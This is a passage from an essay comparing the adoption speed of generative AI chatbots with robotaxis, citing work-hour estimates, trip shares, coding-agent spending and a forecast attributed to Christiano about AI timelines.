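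These corrections are fair, but chatbots have still been adopted much faster than robotaxis. Second Thoughts cites an estimate that generative AI was involved in 0.5% to 3.5% of American work hours in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Robotaxis provide about 0.016% of car trips after six years of public service. Even the low estimate for AI is about 30 times the robotaxi share. AI use is also still climbing steeply where the technology works best. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

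Part of the gap comes from comparing different things. Most people who use a chatbot read its answer before acting on it, so the closest equivalent on the road is supervised driver assistance, which carmakers have sold to the public for years. A driverless car is more like an AI agent that prescribes drugs or moves money with nobody checking. For such work, the robotaxi record is reasonable evidence that permission, liability and rare failures could hold back use for years after the first good demonstration. It is much weaker evidence about work that someone can check easily, or about how soon AI will be able to do either kind of work.

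In 2023, Christiano wrote that self-driving had made him somewhat more cautious about AI timelines. He still put the chance of AI that could cheaply replace any human expert by July 2033 at about 30%.
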